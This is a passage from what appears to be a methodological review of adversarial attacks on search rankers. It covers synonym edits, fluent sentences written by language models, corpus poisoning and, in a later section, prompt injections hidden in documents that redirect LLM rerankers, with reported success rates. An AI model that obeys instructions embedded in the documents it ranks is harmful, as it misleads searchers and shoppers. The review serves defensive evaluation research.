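| Nothing | 48.6% | 36.7 | 6.5% |
| New documents arrive | 37.7% | 34.2 | 3.2% |
| Documents disappear | 66.2% | 55.3 | 15.8% |
| The ranker learns to demote documents that jumped more than 20 places | 19.8% | 17.4 | 0.8% |

Edited documents face more competition when new documents are added and less when others are removed. The removal result therefore needs a comparison with unedited documents. Each update deleted 10% of the collection at random, so after four updates about a third or more of the documents above the target would have disappeared. A document at rank 98 could rise by over 30 places without any edit, at least until new candidates filled the gaps. The gain isolates the effect of the edit only if it is calculated from the document's unedited rank in the new collection. Liu and colleagues do not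 specify whether they used that rank or the document's rank in the old collection.

The last row shows a simple form of adversarial training, in which the ranker learns from attacked documents. It reduced the attack's success more than any other change. It had an even larger effect on an attack that just inserted words from the queries, whose success for all queries fell from 33.9% to 9.3%. However, a page may jump 20 places because its owner improved it. A test of this countermeasure would have to include pages with honest edits and count how many the ranker wrongly demoted.

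### Sentences written by language models

The 2026 study by Bigdeli and colleagues attacks rankers with fluent sentences instead of odd tokens and awkward synonyms. They trained large language models to write a sentence that raises a given passage's rank for a given query, using a ranker's output as feedback. The attacker inserts the sentence and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. The inserted sentence averages about 20 tokens, a large addition to an MS MARCO passage of about 58 words.

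Bigdeli and colleagues used MiniLM, a cross-encoder, to rerank 1,000 BM25 candidates for each of 200 test queries. For each query, they edited five passages from ranks 51 to 100 and the five at ranks 996 to 1,000 to try to move them up. They then ranked the edited passages with four other models, including the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding and the listwise reranker RankZephyr. These are the results of their stronger attack on the passages from ranks 51 to 100.

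| Ranker | Any rise | Top 50 | Top ten | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 99.4% | 95.8% | 44.5% | 59.7 |
| ELECTRA | 97.7% | 92.1% | 43.1% | 100.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 97.6% | 89.6% | 43.1% | 113.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 98.5% | 84.6% | 27.6% | 129.1 |
| RankZephyr | 88.7% | 62.2% | 19.0% | 37.9 |

Fewer passages reached the top ten under Qwen3-Embedding than under the three cross-encoders, although its average gain of 129 places makes it look like the most fragile ranker. A passage that starts at rank 100 can rise at most 99 places, but Bigdeli and colleagues explain that they chose the targets by their ranks under MiniLM, and that the other rankers had placed some of them below rank 100. A fair comparison of gains would require choosing targets separately for each ranker.

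The attack worked least well on RankZephyr, and Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that it is more robust than the other rankers. The evidence is incomplete because the attack was trained on MiniLM's output, so its sentences were not tailored to the other four models. An attack trained on RankZephyr's rankings might do better. Even so, the sentences put nearly one passage in five into RankZephyr's top ten, so using a large language model as the reranker does not remove the problem.

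The attack's success rate depends as much on the choice of queries as on the choice of ranker. On 200 queries from TREC 2019, the same attack moved 79.5% of the passages from ranks 51 to 100 into MiniLM's top ten, compared with 44.5% on the MS MARCO queries.

Under MiniLM, the attack raised every MS MARCO passage that started at ranks 996 to 1,000, by an average of 940.5 places, and put 22.2% of them in the top ten. These passages are a hard test of the attack, but such cases are probably rare in practice because a page owner would more often start with a page related to the query.

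In the tests of this attack, the ranker scores several candidate sentences at each position in the passage, and only the best version counts. This gives the attacker many tries, as in PRADA, even though Bigdeli and colleagues describe the trained language model as needing no further contact with the ranker during an attack. Testing the first sentence the model writes, at a fixed position, would show how well the attack works without those extra tries.

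The study's comparison with six earlier attacks is useful because it used the same targets and rankers for all of them. The new attack's lead depends on where the passages started. It moved 44.5% of passages ranked 51 to 100 into MiniLM's top ten, against 43.5% for an earlier attack called EMPRA. With 1,000 attempts, the margin of error on each figure is at least three percentage points, so that lead could easily be chance. The lead is convincing for passages from the bottom of the list, at 22.2% against 12.2% for the best earlier attack.

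PRADA now has results from three groups of researchers, which show how far its success rate depends on the protocol:

| Test | Ranker | Starting rank | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, passages | BERT | 11 to 100 | Any rise | 91.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, documents | BERT | 95 to 100 on average | A rise for at least half of the group's queries | 86.0% |
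| Liu and colleagues, documents | BERT | 95 to 100 on average | A rise for every query in the group | 15.3% |
| Bigdeli and colleagues, passages | MiniLM | 996 to 1,000 | Any rise | 74.3% |
| Bigdeli and colleagues, passages | MiniLM | 51 to 100 | Any rise | 59.8% |
| Bigdeli and colleagues, passages | RankZephyr | 51 to 100 under MiniLM | Any rise | 25.4% |
| Bigdeli and colleagues, passages | MiniLM | 51 to 100 | Top ten | 1.2% |
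| Bigdeli and colleagues, passages | MiniLM | 996 to 1,000 | Top 50 | 0.0% |

The two tests also differ in their queries, candidate lists and starting ranks, so comparing the 91.4% with the 25.4% does not show that RankZephyr is nearly four times as robust as BERT.

### Passages planted in the collection

In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds new passages to the collection instead of editing existing ones, and builds them so that a retriever will return them for chosen queries. Against a dense retriever, this means finding text whose vector lies close to the vectors of those queries. Because a planted passage has no earlier rank from which to measure a gain, the usual measure is the share of queries for which a planted passage appears in the top k. Evaluators also have to report how many passages the attacker planted and whether the attacker knew the test queries. A passage that works for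 the queries used to build it may fail for new queries on the same subject.

Li and colleagues, who compared BERT-style retrievers with larger ones on altered queries, also tested corpus poisoning. White-box attacks were less effective against retrievers built on large language models than against BERT-style ones. Passages that an attacker built on a different retriever, without access to the target, largely failed.

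The white-box result could mean that the larger retrievers are more robust. It could also mean that the attack methods are better suited to BERT-style retrievers, since researchers have studied these attacks mostly on those models.

The failure of transferred passages also doesn't generalize to attackers who know more about the target ranker. Liu and colleagues trained a substitute model to imitate their target. The substitute's MRR@10 on MS MARCO was 0.354, close to the target's 0.386. Edits developed on the substitute raised documents for every query in the group 48.6% of the time on the real target, compared with 49.8% when the substitute itself was the target. Both models were versions of BERT, and the substitute had learned from the target's own rankings, which probably made the transfer unusually easy.

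The sentences in Bigdeli and colleagues' study transferred well between quite different rankers, perhaps because almost any ranker scores a fluent sentence on the subject of the query as relevant. A passage built from one network's parameters can instead exploit a quirk specific to that network.

A useful test would run the same retriever against attackers with no access to it, access only to its rankings, and full access, and report the three results separately. A security study by Ben-Tov and Sharif, which Li and colleagues cite, looks at weaknesses in dense search more broadly.

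### Does the edited document still read naturally?

If an edit turns a page into nonsense, readers will leave and a spam filter may remove it. Researchers usually check for this with automatic scores. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text, so fluent text tends to have a low perplexity. An acceptability score is a classifier's judgement of whether the text is well formed. Bigdeli and colleagues calculated both for several attacks:

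| Text | Perplexity | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 118.4 | 0.5 |
| Tokens from *BERT Rankers are Brittle* | 135.3 | 0.2 |
| Sentences from the 2026 attack | 42.5 | 0.8 |

By these scores, the older attacks visibly damage the text and the new one does not. But fluent text can still be out of place. For the query "how long is a day on ven", the 2026 attack inserted a sentence about the length of a day on Venus into a passage about waiting times for disability hearings. Each sentence is grammatical, so fluency scores would barely change, but a reader would notice at once. That passage did not reach the target rank, but if it had, its fluency scores would not have disqualified it.

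Human readers can catch such cases if the test mixes edited and original documents without telling readers which is which. In Wu and colleagues' test, three people judged 88% of the original documents to be unedited, compared with 85% of the documents edited by PRADA and 6% of those edited by an attack that repeated the query many times. Including the originals is essential because it shows how often readers wrongly suspect an unedited document, which was 12% of the time in this test.

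Human judgments also vary between studies. When Liu and colleagues asked three other people the same question about a smaller sample, the three judged only 62% of PRADA's documents to be unedited, compared with 89% of the originals. In this study, PRADA promoted each document for a whole group of queries, which may have led to stranger replacements.

At the strictest setting that Wu and colleagues tried, a spam filter caught 19.2% of PRADA's documents and 99.4% of documents that repeated the query. At a looser setting, it caught 7.1% and 81.0%. These rates, too, are only useful alongside the share of original documents that the filter flags at the same setting, since a filter that flagged everything would catch every attack.

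Requiring attacks to use natural text makes them weaker. When Liu and colleagues removed that requirement, the rate of success for every query in the group rose from 48.6% to 55.8%, but the share of documents that readers took to be unedited fell from 82% to 14%. The unrestricted attack tests what a ranker can withstand by itself, while the 48.6% rate applies to a search engine that has other ways of catching bad text.

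### Has the edited document become more relevant?

If a page didn't answer the query and someone edits it so that it does, the page should rank higher, and the higher rank should not count as a successful attack.

Bigdeli and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring that the inserted sentences in their training examples neither contain the query nor directly answer it. But some sentences in their analysis of failed attacks nearly break this rule or do break it. For the query "what is oxycodone", the attack inserted a sentence that calls oxycodone a prescribed opioid and describes some of its properties. For "what county is toledo oh in?", the inserted sentence mentions Lucas County, which is the answer. These edits did not lift their passages to the target ranks, but similar sentences among the successful edits would inflate the success rate, and none of the study's automatic scores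 would reveal them. The similarity scores compare the edited passage with the original, not with the query.

The best check is for people to grade the original and edited documents for the query without knowing which is which or where either ranked. If the attack only inserts text, the original text is still there, so judges can save time by grading the insertion separately, mainly on whether it provides any of the information the searcher wanted. For synonym attacks, judges have to read the whole document, since a replacement can change facts anywhere in it.

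Asking a language model to do the grading would be cheaper but risky. Li and colleagues report that Tamber and Lin showed that content injected into a document can mislead language models that judge relevance. If an inserted sentence misleads both the ranker and the judge, the judge gives the edited document a higher grade, and the tester concludes that the author improved it instead of counting a successful attack. The ranker then looks more robust than it is. Using a different model as the judge may help, but fluent sentences transfer between rankers, which suggests that different models can make the same mistake. If a language model does grade the documents, people should check a sample of the edited ones, especially those whose grade went up.

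The final success rate should count an edit as a success only if it passes every check. Suppose 45 of 100 edited documents reach the top ten, 36 of those read naturally, and 27 of the 36 are no more relevant than before. The success rate is then 27%. Multiplying the separate pass rates for each check could give the wrong figure, because the sentences that raise a document's rank most may also be the most likely to contain an answer or to look out of place.

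The tester should also look at what the promoted document displaced. In the ranking for "who is the bad guy in lord of the rings" that scored an nDCG@10 of 0.65, inserting an irrelevant page in first place would push everything else down and reduce the score to 0.53. Moving the same page from rank 90 to rank 30 would leave the score unchanged.

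## Testing against instructions hidden in documents

Synonyms and added sentences raise a document's rank by making it look more relevant. When the reranker is a large language model, an author can also add instructions on how to rank, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. The author needs no access to the model, and the same fixed text can work on many documents. Testing for this weakness therefore takes little effort, but the results depend heavily on which documents the tester alters and how they measure the damage.

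### Why a reranker can mistake a document for an instruction

A pairwise, listwise or setwise prompt contains the researcher's instruction, the query and several documents. The model receives them as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. With a database, a programmer can avoid this problem by sending the search term separately from the command, so the database never runs the term as a command.

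Many prompts put labels or separators around the documents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer where a text comes from by how it sounds, even when this contradicts its label. A model can therefore follow a passage in a document because it is written like an instruction. A BERT cross-encoder doesn't have this weakness because it always outputs a relevance score, though words added to a document can still change that score.

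A hidden instruction may also have no effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. To find out whether an attack on a reranker succeeded, the tester has to compare the ranking of the altered documents with a ranking of clean ones.

### A clean run, then one altered passage

Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, made this comparison on small sets of passages from TREC 2019 and 2020. For pairwise ranking, they matched a passage of grade 3 with one of a lower grade. For listwise ranking, they used four passages of different grades. They first had each model rank the clean passages, then added a fixed text to one passage that the model had not put first and ran the model again. An attack succeeded if the altered passage came first. Most success rates come from about 4,000 attempts.

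They tried two texts. The task attack replaces the task of judging relevance with a different one that the altered passage is sure to win. The criteria attack keeps the task but redefines relevance in the altered passage's favour.

On TREC 2019, the criteria attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time against both Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini with all three ranking methods. Against the smaller Qwen3-8B, it succeeded 27% of the time with pairwise ranking, 62% with setwise and 29% with listwise. Qian and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better. The task attack fits this pattern less well, since with pairwise ranking it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B and 85.3% against the larger Qwen3-14B.

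In their test on web pages, by contrast, the attack had less effect on the larger model. They took the top ten Google results for each of ten queries on popular topics and added the criteria attack to the end of the page that the model ranked last. They repeated this with eleven pairwise prompts and measured how far the page moved. Averaged over queries, the shift ranged from 2.10 to 4.70 places under Llama-3-8B and from 0.75 to 2.25 places under Llama-3-70B, depending on the prompt. The shift was smaller under the 70B model with every prompt.

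This result comes from very little data. All eleven prompts used the same few queries, so they do not confirm it independently. The averages for the 70B model are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they cover only eight of the ten queries. Still, web pages are usually much longer than TREC passages, so the added text makes up a smaller share of the page, and the larger model may be better at ignoring it there.

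In a third experiment, Qian and colleagues altered every grade-0 passage among the top 100 candidates for the TREC queries. On the 2019 queries, nDCG@10 fell from 0.693 to 0.105 with Llama-3-8B and from 0.743 to 0.074 with Llama-3-70B. The larger model was therefore less robust here, although it had been more robust on web pages.

### Repeating the test with more models

In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on sampled sets and added a more detailed reranking experiment. They tested models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4.1-mini, whose size is not public. Besides the two TREC collections, they used four from BEIR: TREC-COVID (biomedicine), Touché-2020 (arguments), SciFact (fact checking) and DBpedia (entities).

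The table shows success rates on TREC 2019 with the text at the end of the passage.

| Model | Pairwise, task | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, task | Setwise, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% |
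| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 56.0% | 39.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 94.9% | 90.5% |

With setwise ranking, larger models are generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability levels off at around 12 to 14 billion parameters. With pairwise ranking, vulnerability to the criteria attack varies erratically with size. Qwen3-1.7B is less vulnerable than both Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-14B, so a test of only two models could suggest that size either protects a model or makes it more vulnerable, depending on which two are compared.

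Results for a single model can also change between laboratories. The two studies' success rates for pairwise and setwise ranking differed by less than six percentage points on average. For Qwen3-8B, however, the criteria attack's success rate fell from 27% to 8% with pairwise ranking and rose from 62% to 84% with setwise. Yin and colleagues used the original code and suspect that differences in software and hardware caused the gaps. Differences of ten or twenty points between models may therefore not be reliable.

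Both studies excluded attempts where the model gave an invalid answer. This matters most for listwise ranking, which requires the model to write a complete list. For the task attack on Llama-3.3-70B, Qian and colleagues counted 2,749 successes among 3,482 valid answers (79%), and Yin and colleagues counted 1,595 among 2,919 (55%). If each study made 4,096 attempts, the success rates over all attempts were 67% and 39%. Part of the difference comes from an error in the original listwise attack text, which Yin and colleagues corrected. A report should give the number of invalid answers for both the clean and altered runs, since an attack that makes the model's answer unusable also does damage.

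The position of the added text also affects how often an attack succeeds. With pairwise ranking, Qian and colleagues' criteria attack on Qwen3-32B succeeded 95% of the time at the end of a passage and 59% at the start, although they concluded that placement made no difference. Yin and colleagues found almost the same drop. With setwise ranking, the criteria attack typically succeeded about 20 percentage points more often at the end than at the start for the Qwen3 models.

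Neither study describes a control run with harmless text of the same length, so success rates as low as 4% or 8% might not come from the instruction at all.

### The full reranking run

To measure the damage to search results, Yin and colleagues reranked BM25's top 100 candidates with setwise prompts of four passages each. They added the attack text to every candidate with a relevance grade of 0 and left the relevant ones unchanged. The last column averages four runs, one for each combination of the two attack texts and two positions, the start or end of the passages.

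| Model | Setwise success, task attack at end | nDCG@10, clean | nDCG@10, task attack at end | nDCG@10, average of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 6.3% | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.700 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8.2% | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.0% | 0.673 | 0.283 | 0.406 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.5% | 0.550 | 0.148 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 0.718 | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 0.716 | 0.160 | 0.244 |
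| Gemma-3-27B | 94.9% | 0.720 | 0.090 | 0.173 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 0.729 | 0.074 | 0.144 |

BM25 alone scores 0.506, so reranking with most of these models made the results much worse. The average nDCG@10 over all 15 models in this experiment fell from 0.658 to 0.295, a 55% drop. The attacks hardly affected two Flan-T5 models and Gemma-3-1B. For the other twelve, the average fell from 0.691 to 0.235, a 66% drop.

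Gemma-3-1B has a low attack success rate and loses no ranking quality under attack, but only because it ranks so badly to begin with. Yin and colleagues explain that it failed to produce valid output. Reporting only the attack success rate would make it look like one of the safest choices.

Whether larger models are affected more also depends on how one measures the loss. With the task attack at the end, Qwen3-0.6B lost 0.40 and Qwen3-32B lost 0.56, and both fell to about 0.15. The larger model lost more mainly because its clean score was higher. Relative to their clean scores, the models lost 73% and 78%. The largest model in a family was not always the worst affected. Averaged over the four attacks, Qwen3-14B lost more than Qwen3-32B, and Gemma-3-12B lost slightly more than Gemma-3-27B.

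For 14 of the 15 models, hidden text at the end of a document lowered nDCG@10 more than text at the start, by an average of 0.11. The exception was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It also had the largest average loss, 0.588, so the mixture-of-experts design did not protect it.

### Why Flan-T5 resisted

Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder reads the whole input, using context from both sides of each token, and its decoder writes the answer. The other models in the study have only a decoder, which processes the text from left to right.

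Flan-T5-XL and Llama-3.1-8B both score 0.695 on clean passages, but averaged over the four attacks, Flan-T5-XL scores 0.700 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.285. So Flan-T5's resistance isn't a side effect of poor ranking, as Gemma-3-1B's is. On the sampled sets, attacks succeeded only 3.2% of the time against the 0.8-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and 3.3% against the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, averaged over pairwise and setwise ranking. The study also reports success rates of 0% with listwise ranking, but these aren't evidence of resistance, because Flan-T5 gave invalid answers to listwise prompts even when the passages were clean.

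Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions makes the model less sensitive to text at the end of the prompt, and that training to fill in missing spans of text may help it detect inconsistencies, but they did not test either explanation. Both resistant models come from one family, which differs from the others in both training data and design, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these matters. Training a decoder-only model on the same data would be a better test.

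Flan-T5's scores rose slightly in some runs. The smaller version went from 0.660 to 0.685 with the task attack at the start of the passages. The protocol may have caused this, because only non-relevant passages contained the added text. A model that ranked passages with odd text lower would have scored higher without judging relevance any better. Altering some relevant passages too would remove this clue.

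### What one successful attack costs

The attack success rate counts every promotion equally, while the cost in nDCG depends on which documents the altered one overtakes. If an attack puts an irrelevant document above three relevant ones of equal grade, they drop to places 2, 3 and 4, and a perfect nDCG@10 falls to 0.73:

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{0.63+0.50+0.43}{1+0.63+0.50} \approx 0.73$$

If the altered document instead overtakes another irrelevant one, the score stays at 1. The attack may still count as successful, for example if the model was choosing the best of four irrelevant documents. The score can also fall less when the altered document is somewhat relevant. If the only relevant documents have grades 3 and 2, swapping them lowers the score to 0.83.

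Because of these differences, the test with the higher attack success rate can have the smaller average loss. Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time on one collection, but only 20% of the successes put an irrelevant document above three relevant ones, lowering the score by 0.27, and the rest don't lower it. The average loss is 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.27 = 0.05. If attacks on another collection succeed 60% of the time and 80% of the successes cause this loss, the average is 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.27 = 0.13, more than twice as large.

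Yin and colleagues found a real case of this mismatch. Attacks succeeded more often on DBpedia than on any other collection, but nDCG@10 fell less there than on TREC 2019. The success rate may be high because DBpedia's documents average only 50 words, so the added text makes up more of each document. Consistent with this explanation, attacks succeeded less often on Touché-2020, where documents average 292 words.

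The smaller loss is harder to explain. Yin and colleagues link it to a tendency for better-performing models to lose more under attack, but they compared the same models on both collections. It could also come from lower clean scores on DBpedia, or from a different mix of relevant and irrelevant documents among the candidates. Counting how many relevant documents each altered document overtook would help separate these causes.

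Attack success is a better guide when comparing models on similar data. Across models, attack success rates on the TREC and BEIR collections had a correlation of 0.97, and the models attacked most successfully on TREC 2019 also tended to lose the most nDCG there.

### Altering every non-relevant candidate

The largest losses in both studies come from runs in which the tester altered every candidate of grade 0. In the example with three relevant documents, the score depends on how many altered documents end up above them:

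| Altered documents above the relevant ones | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.00 |

One altered document can lower a perfect nDCG@10 by at most 0.37, which happens when the query has only one relevant document. With the task attack at the end of documents, Llama-3.3-70B's nDCG@10 fell by an average of 0.65 across all queries, so many queries must have had several altered documents near the top.

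An ordinary attacker could not arrange this. They would have to know which candidates the retriever will pick and which of them are irrelevant, and be able to edit all the irrelevant ones, including pages on other people's websites. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are often unlikely in practice. The run is still useful as a stress test because it shows the reranker has almost no resistance of its own, but it doesn't predict how much one page with hidden instructions would degrade a search engine's results.

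If hiding instructions in documents became common, many page owners might do it independently, including some whose pages are relevant. A realistic test of this case would therefore alter a random share of all candidates, perhaps 1%, 10% and 50%. If one prompt contained several altered documents, their instructions would also compete with each other. To simulate a single attacker, the tester should alter one document per query and report both how often it reaches the top ten and how much nDCG@10 changes.

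### Optimised text in product lists

Hidden text can read like part of a product description rather than an instruction. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, built such texts, each about 30 tokens long, with a program that adds one token at a time. The program uses the model's gradients to find tokens that make the target product more likely to rank first, then balances that gain against how natural the text sounds.

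They tested four rerankers with 7 to 8 billion parameters on lists of books, cameras and coffee machines. They shuffled each list and repeated every test with ten random seeds. Each list had ten products, and each product took a turn as the target, so the average rank without an attack is 5.5. The optimised text improved it to between 2.36 and 5.33, depending on the model and product category. Text optimised only to sound natural gave an average rank of 5.81 with Llama-3.1-8B, so extra length alone did not help.

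Camera texts built on Llama-3.1-8B also worked on the other three open models, with average ranks of 3.32 to 3.92. On GPT-5.1 the average was 5.76, slightly worse than 5.5. Xing and colleagues call this partially effective because an older attack did worse, at 5.95, but neither attack improved the average rank compared with no attack.

### One altered product in a whole search

In all of these tests, the reranker receives the altered document directly. In a real search system, the added text could also stop the retriever from finding the document. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested this on Amazon shopping queries in *Can It Reach the Generator?*. They altered one product per query, rebuilt the index and ran the search again. The retriever passed ten products to Qwen3-8B, which reranked them as a list, and the top five went to a language model that recommended three.

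The table shows results for products that ranked tenth before the attack, with BM25 as the retriever. With fixed candidates, the altered product kept its place in the reranker's input.

| Added text | Still retrieved | Top five, fixed candidates | Top five, whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria attack from Qian and colleagues | 50.5% | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| Optimised text from Xing and colleagues | 78.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
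| Text that a language model wrote and refined | 91.0% | 60.0% | 62.5% |

The criteria attack looks about four times as effective when the test skips retrieval. Its text is unrelated to the product, so adding it weakens the product's match with the query, and half of the altered products dropped out of BM25's top ten. Products that started at rank six could fall further before leaving the top ten, and 67.5% of them were still retrieved and 40.5% reached the top five.

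The text a language model wrote did better because it often repeated the query, which helps retrieval. Adding only the query words would be a useful comparison.

The optimised text from Xing and colleagues barely worked even with fixed candidates, although Yin and colleagues optimised it for the same Qwen3-8B model. Yin and colleagues point out that the program optimises the text to influence the final recommendations, not the reranker. The product's place in the prompt also mattered. With the criteria attack, moving the same altered products from sixth to tenth place in the reranker's input raised the share that reached its top three from 31% to 66%, so a test that always puts the altered document last would overstate the risk to this reranker.

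These figures come from one reranker tested on product descriptions. A larger reranker might promote more of the altered products that reach it, but it couldn't promote the half that BM25 no longer retrieved.

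## Checking a claim that a ranker has been made robust

Training a retriever on misspelled queries can greatly reduce the damage from typos, but the size of the improvement depends on which typos are used in the test. In *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, the best training method removed 61% of the loss in MRR from computer-generated typos but only 37% of the loss from real ones. Testing only on computer-generated typos would therefore have overstated how well the retriever handles real ones.

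Researchers have also trained rankers on attacked documents and built rankers with mathematical guarantees of robustness. Both approaches can appear stronger than they are, in different ways.

### Training on altered queries

Ma, dos Santos and Arnold (2021), in *Contrastive Fine-tuning Improves Robustness for Neural Rankers*, changed how a cross-encoder learns. In ordinary training, the ranker learns to score a relevant passage above an irrelevant one for the same query. Ma and colleagues added a loss that also compares different queries:

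$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{0,\; m + D(a,k^+) - D(a,k^-)\}$$

Here a and k⁺ are the network's vectors for two different queries, each paired with its own relevant passage, and k⁻ is the vector for a query paired with an irrelevant passage. D is the distance between two vectors. The loss is zero once k⁺ is closer to a than k⁻ is, by at least the margin m. The main version of the method therefore trains the network using only relevance labels, without any altered queries.

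The test used altered versions of 243 questions from WikiQA, a collection of questions with candidate answers from Wikipedia. A T5 model turned the questions into headlines, paraphrased them and changed their grammatical voice ("The economy of early Vancouver was fueled by what?"), and people removed the bad rewordings. The table shows mean average precision for a BERT cross-encoder.

| Training | Original | Headline | Paraphrase | Change of voice |
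|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.821 | 0.753 | 0.794 | 0.726 |
| Ordinary, larger batches | 0.830 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.772 |
| Contrastive | 0.838 | 0.767 | 0.818 | 0.775 |
| Ordinary, with paraphrases added | Not given | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.789 |
| Contrastive, with paraphrases | Not given | 0.751 | 0.812 | 0.803 |

The contrastive loss appears to help most with changes of voice, where the score rises by 0.049. But the method also uses larger batches (more examples per training step), which alone raise the score by 0.046. The test set for changes of voice is also tiny. Every reported share of correct top answers on it is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 questions. However, when the training data came from a related collection, larger batches made results worse and the contrastive loss made them better.

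Part of the gain also comes from better ranking in general. The contrastive loss raised BERT's score on misspelled questions from 0.768 to 0.794, but it also raised the score on the original questions, so the drop caused by typos shrank only from 0.053 to 0.044. The evidence of robustness is stronger for a second ranker, built on the language model BART, whose score rose from 0.825 to 0.837 on misspelled questions but fell from 0.858 to 0.846 on the original ones.

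The fourth row of the table shows a risk of training on altered queries. Adding paraphrases to the training data improved results on paraphrases and changes of voice but lowered the headline score from 0.753 to 0.700. A test on paraphrases alone would have missed this drop. Pairing each question with its paraphrase in the contrastive loss avoided nearly all of the harm. For both methods, the same T5 model generated the training paraphrases and the test questions, so the gains may be smaller for questions reworded by people.

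### Generated typos in training and testing

The 2024 method by Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas trains dense retrievers on many misspellings of each query at once. It builds on dual learning, in which the retriever learns to find the right query for a passage as well as the right passage for a query. In the earlier form of dual learning, only the correctly spelled query counts as right. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also count up to 40 misspelled versions:

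$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q \in S}\Big[\log\Big(e^{s(p,q)}+\sum_{n \in N}e^{s(p,n)}\Big)-s(p,q)\Big]$$

Here p is the passage, S contains the query and its misspellings, N contains other queries, and s measures similarity. Minimising the loss pulls every spelling of the query towards the passage.

The next table gives MRR@10 for MS MARCO and nDCG@10 for DL-Typo, the set of 60 real misspelled queries. Self-teaching is an older technique that trains the retriever to give a misspelled query the same scores as the original.

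| Training | MS MARCO, clean | MS MARCO, generated typos | DL-Typo, corrected | DL-Typo, real typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.331 | 0.140 | 0.677 | 0.264 |
| Dual learning, correct queries | 0.332 | 0.140 | 0.679 | 0.269 |
| Dual learning, all spellings | 0.335 | 0.213 | 0.699 | 0.347 |
| Dual learning and self-teaching | 0.334 | 0.259 | 0.681 | 0.412 |
| The same, with all spellings in both | 0.335 | 0.261 | 0.687 | 0.426 |

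Typo training clearly works here, and it does not reduce performance on clean queries. The new loss contributes much less than its largest reported gain, from 0.140 to 0.213, because that gain is measured against a retriever trained without typos. Compared with the best earlier method, which did train on typos, the new loss adds 0.002 on generated typos and 0.014 on real ones. Only the second gain is statistically significant.

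The best retriever still does much worse on real typos, with an nDCG@10 38% lower than on the corrected queries. Some of that gap may come from unjudged passages, since the DL-Typo judges read only the results of seven earlier retrievers. A spell checker is also hard to beat. Zhuang and Zuccon's BERT retriever, without any typo training, scored 0.716 on these queries when used with Bing's spell checker.

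Generated test typos are especially easy for a ranker when the same program made its training typos. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* used one program to make the typos for both training and testing. The best retriever trained on these typos had an MRR@10 of 0.291 on clean MS MARCO queries and 0.228 on misspelled ones, a drop of 22%. When the same program misspelled only words in phrases that the query shared with the relevant passage, the score was 0.176, 40% below the clean score.

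Neither typo paper tests synonyms, paraphrases or reordered words, so their results support only a claim about typos. A broader claim requires testing on a typo generator and at least one other kind of change, both kept out of training.

### Training on attacked documents

In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed perturbation-invariant adversarial training (PIAT), in which the ranker learns from attacked documents. They start by splitting a ranker's error under attack into two parts:

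$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The natural error, R_nat, is the share of documents the ranker places wrongly before any attack. The boundary error, R_bdy, is the share it places correctly but that some allowed edit could push up.

Suppose a ranker puts 30 of 100 documents in the wrong position, and an attacker could push up 40 of the other 70 by replacing words with synonyms. The natural error is then 0.30, the boundary error 0.40 and the robust error 0.70.

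Measuring the boundary error requires the right position of every document, which MS MARCO does not provide. Liu and colleagues instead reduce violations of perturbation invariance, meaning the share of all documents that some allowed edit can move. This share is an upper bound on the boundary error. If the attacker can also move 20 of the 30 misplaced documents in the example, counting them raises the bound to 0.60, which is 0.20 above the boundary error. The excess can't be larger than the natural error, at least if we ignore edits that can only push a correctly placed document down, so the bound is fairly tight for a ranker that misplaces few documents.

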